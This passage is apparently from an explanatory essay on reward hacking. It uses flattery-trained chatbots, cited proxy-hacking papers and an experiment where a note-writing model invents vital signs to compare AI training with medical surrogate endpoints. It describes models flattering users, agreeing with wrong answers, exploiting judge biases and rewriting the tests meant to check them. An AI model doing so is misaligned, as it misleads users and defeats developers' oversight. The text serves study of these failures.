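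Independent error can remove all the benefit of selection, but even with Cauchy errors, the expected result is no worse than a random pick. If a candidate had a higher true value and the same error, its score would be higher too, so it would be at least as likely to win. In ACCORD and CHOIR the strict target did harm, which independent error can't fully explain.

### Errors that favour bad answers

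A proxy can do harm if it overrates answers that are worse than average. Suppose 49% of a chatbot's answers are poor, with a true value and a score of 0, and 50% are good, with a true value and a score of 1. The remaining 1% flatter the user into a mistake. Their true value is −1, but users like them and give them a score of 2. Across all answers, score and value have a correlation of 0.83, which most developers would find reassuring.

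The standard training objective is the score minus a penalty for departing from the base model, which is the model before training. Its exact solution multiplies the base model's probability of each answer by e^(β × score), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. β is the strength of training, and a weaker penalty means a larger β.

| Strength β | Share of flattering answers | Average score | Average true value |
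|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 4% | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.01 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 52% | 1.51 | −0.04 |
| 6 | 89% | 1.89 | −0.78 |

Light training improves the chatbot, mostly by replacing poor answers with good ones. Stronger training replaces good answers with flattering ones, so the true value falls sharply while the score keeps rising. This surrogate paradox appears only above a certain training strength. At β = 4, the correlation between score and value among the chatbot's new answers is −0.96.

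Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give a general formula for the effect of such training:

change in true value = Cov(value, e^(β × score) ÷ average of e^(β × score))

Cov is the covariance over the base model's answers. It is positive if answers with a higher value tend to get more weight. Independent error can't make it negative, but flattering answers can, because at β = 4 each one gets about 3,000 times the weight of a poor answer and 55 times the weight of a good one.

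The formula also explains some well-known early results. In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues trained language models on proxy reward models and found that quality rose and then fell as training went on. They measured quality with a larger reward model, which was itself a proxy for people's judgment. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the loss from an imperfect proxy depends exponentially on the proxy's error divided by the penalty. A small increase in training strength can therefore make a minor flaw in the proxy serious.

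A proxy can also do harm without overrating anything, if it leaves out something that competes for the same resources. The philosopher Sven Neth gives an example in *Against Proxy Optimization*. The value of a situation is happiness x plus beauty y, both at least zero, and limited resources require 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Someone who starts with 3 of each has a total value of 6. If they maximise happiness alone, happiness rises to about 4.25 but beauty falls to zero, so the total drops to 4.25. Likewise, a tutoring chatbot trained on ratings might fill a half-hour lesson with entertaining explanations and leave no time for practice questions.

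Neth criticises an earlier claim by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that this kind of optimisation eventually does harm under plausible conditions. Someone who starts with 2 of each also ends at 4.25, slightly better than the original 4. Whether maximising a proxy does harm depends on how good the starting point was and how far the neglected quality can fall, so a developer with a poor chatbot has less to lose than one with a good chatbot.

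### Proxies that cannot be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a proxy can be safe however hard training pushes it. It calls a proxy "hackable" if one policy, meaning a way for the system to behave, can score higher on the proxy than another policy but have lower true value. If the system may choose at random between actions, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true value does, or either the proxy or the true value is the same for every policy.

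The condition is so strict because a system can randomise between actions. Suppose that actions A, B and C have true values of 0, 1 and 3 and proxy scores of 0, 2 and 3. Both measures rank the actions in the same order. But a system that does A half the time and C the other half averages 1.5 on both measures. If it switches to always doing B, its score rises to 2 and its true value falls to 1. To rule out all such cases, the proxy has to match the order of the true values and the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

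Other safe proxies exist when the system has only a limited set of policies. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that chooses which of three equally valuable rooms to clean. If the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom, a plan with a higher score never cleans fewer rooms, so the proxy is unhackable. Counting only the attic makes the proxy hackable, because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

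This definition is too strict to test whether a proxy is useful. A proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the true ranking of even one pair of policies, even if training would never move from one to the other. Blood pressure would fail too, since some drug could presumably lower it and still kill patients. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are conservative and suggest studying proxies that are safe under limited optimisation.

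*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) requires only that the proxy correlate with the true value under the base policy, such as the model's behaviour before training. It defines reward hacking as optimising such a proxy in a way that leaves the true value lower than under the base policy. In one of the paper's simulations, self-driving cars influence traffic in which all the other drivers are human. When the cars drive as people do, higher average speed goes with shorter journey times, but training the cars to increase average speed made journeys take longer.

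They prove that staying close to the base policy protects the true value. For a chatbot that gives single answers, their guarantee comes to

gain in true value ≥ (gain in score − √((1 − r²) × D)) ÷ r

where r is the correlation and both gains are in standard deviations of the base model's answers. D measures how far the chatbot has moved from its original behaviour. To calculate it, one squares the new probability of each answer, divides by the old one, adds up the results and subtracts 1. This grows very quickly when rare answers become common. In the flattery example, it guarantees an average true value of at least 0.65 at β = 2, where the actual value is 0.67. At β = 4, it guarantees only −0.08.

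Developers commonly penalise changes in the probabilities of a system's individual actions. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalised changes in how often the system reaches each situation and takes a given action there. Systems trained this way scored higher on the true objective in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in RLHF.

The guarantee depends on knowing r, which developers have to estimate by checking the true value of some answers. If they check 100 typical answers from the flattery example, there is a 37% chance that none is flattering. The correlation will then look perfect, and the formula will seem to allow training without any penalty.

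Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider what happens with no such limit. Their agent knows its environment and finds the best possible strategy for a fixed objective that rewards outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, the result is worse than if the agent had done nothing useful, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. An agent that acts at random is harmless because it lacks the skill to change much. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount prevents this outcome and yields valuable results, much as moderate training does in the flattery example. The proof assumes that nobody corrects the objective along the way. Developers now make such corrections regularly, so the result is more relevant to systems that people can no longer correct in time.

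### Checking the answers that training will favour

The usual remedy is to train for a while, ask people to rate the new model's answers, update the reward model and train again. Each round requires more ratings and another training run.

Another option is to average several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the models' errors are independent and average out to zero, training on the averaged reward approaches what training on the true value would achieve. The shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of models. But if every model learned from users who like flattery, they all overrate it, and averaging them doesn't remove that shared error.

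Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose to choose more carefully which answers experts check. Their method, envelope sampling, has four steps:

1. The developer works out which answers the model would give after training on the uncorrected judge.
2. The developer takes a sample of those answers, with extra weight on the rarer ones.
3. Experts label the sample, and the developer uses the labels to correct the judge.
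4. The developer trains the original model on the corrected judge.

In the flattery example, 52% of answers are flattering after training at β = 4. A sample of five answers from that version would include at least one flattering answer 97% of the time, compared with 63% for a sample of 100 answers from the original chatbot. Toxicologists similarly give animals much higher doses than any patient will take, so that rare harms become common enough to see.

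The researchers tried the method on a small model that writes medical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded complete notes, including vital signs such as pulse and temperature, so the model could raise its score by inventing them. At first, 1.6% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs. The researchers corrected the judge using eight labelled notes and then trained the model. When the eight were typical notes, that share rose to 19.8%, and quality on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.651 to 0.563. When they came from envelope sampling, the share fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, and quality was 0.658.

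Envelope sampling prevented the harm, but training on the corrected judge barely improved quality. The quality ratings came from GPT-5.6 Terra, a stronger model, rather than from doctors.

In a second experiment, a model answered general knowledge questions with known right answers after the user had suggested a wrong one, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Training on the uncorrected judge would have raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on typical answers would still have left the error rate above 33%, but with envelope sampling it would have been 2.1%. The researchers could calculate these effects exactly because the model had only two possible answers to each question, which is not true of real conversations.

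The mathematical case for the method assumes that the judge is already fairly accurate, which developers usually can't verify. More importantly, the method needs someone who can label an answer soon after seeing it. A doctor can check whether a patient's temperature was invented, but no expert can tell from an explanation of algebra how the student will do in an exam six months later.

### How AI training differs from drug testing

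A proxy can be less trustworthy in AI than in medicine because a model can learn about its grader. Drug companies learn what regulators accept and choose which compounds to develop accordingly, but the compounds themselves don't learn. Wang and colleagues describe how a model's behavior can escalate from long or flattering answers to invented reasoning and appeals to a particular judge's biases, and then to rewriting the tests that are supposed to check its work. A model trained on harmless-looking shortcuts in one task can also go on to deceive in others. When developers update the grader in response, the model and grader may end up with the same blind spots.

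Training on a score also changes the behaviour for which the developer validated it, leading to answers that were rare or absent during validation. A surrogate's record can likewise be a poor guide to a new class of drug, as fluoride showed, but the drug that reaches pharmacies is the one that patients took in the trial, usually at a similar dose.

Drug companies also screen large numbers of compounds for their effect on a marker and pursue the most promising, so the selection examples apply to them too. However, they test only a few of these compounds in people, and they do so before selling them.

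Other differences favour AI developers. They can give the same question to the old and new versions of a model and compare the answers, whereas no investigator can see how one patient would have fared both with and without a drug. They can repeat this thousands of times and read every answer that changed. They lose this advantage once a person acts on the advice, because nobody can see how that person would have fared with the other answer.

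Developers can also randomise users between versions at little cost and restore the old version within hours. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days, while doctors had prescribed encainide for more than two years before CAST revealed the danger. But restoring the old version doesn't undo decisions people have already made on bad advice, and audits after release detect only the harms they measure.

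Developers can also save copies of a model at several points during training. In the flattery example, checking the true value of each copy's answers would show that β = 2 is better than β = 4, even if nobody had thought to look for flattery. Each copy is like a separate treatment target, and ACCORD needed 10,251 patients and several years to compare two targets. For a slow outcome such as exam results, the developer would still have to wait months, but could randomly assign students to five copies and compare all five at the end of the same term.
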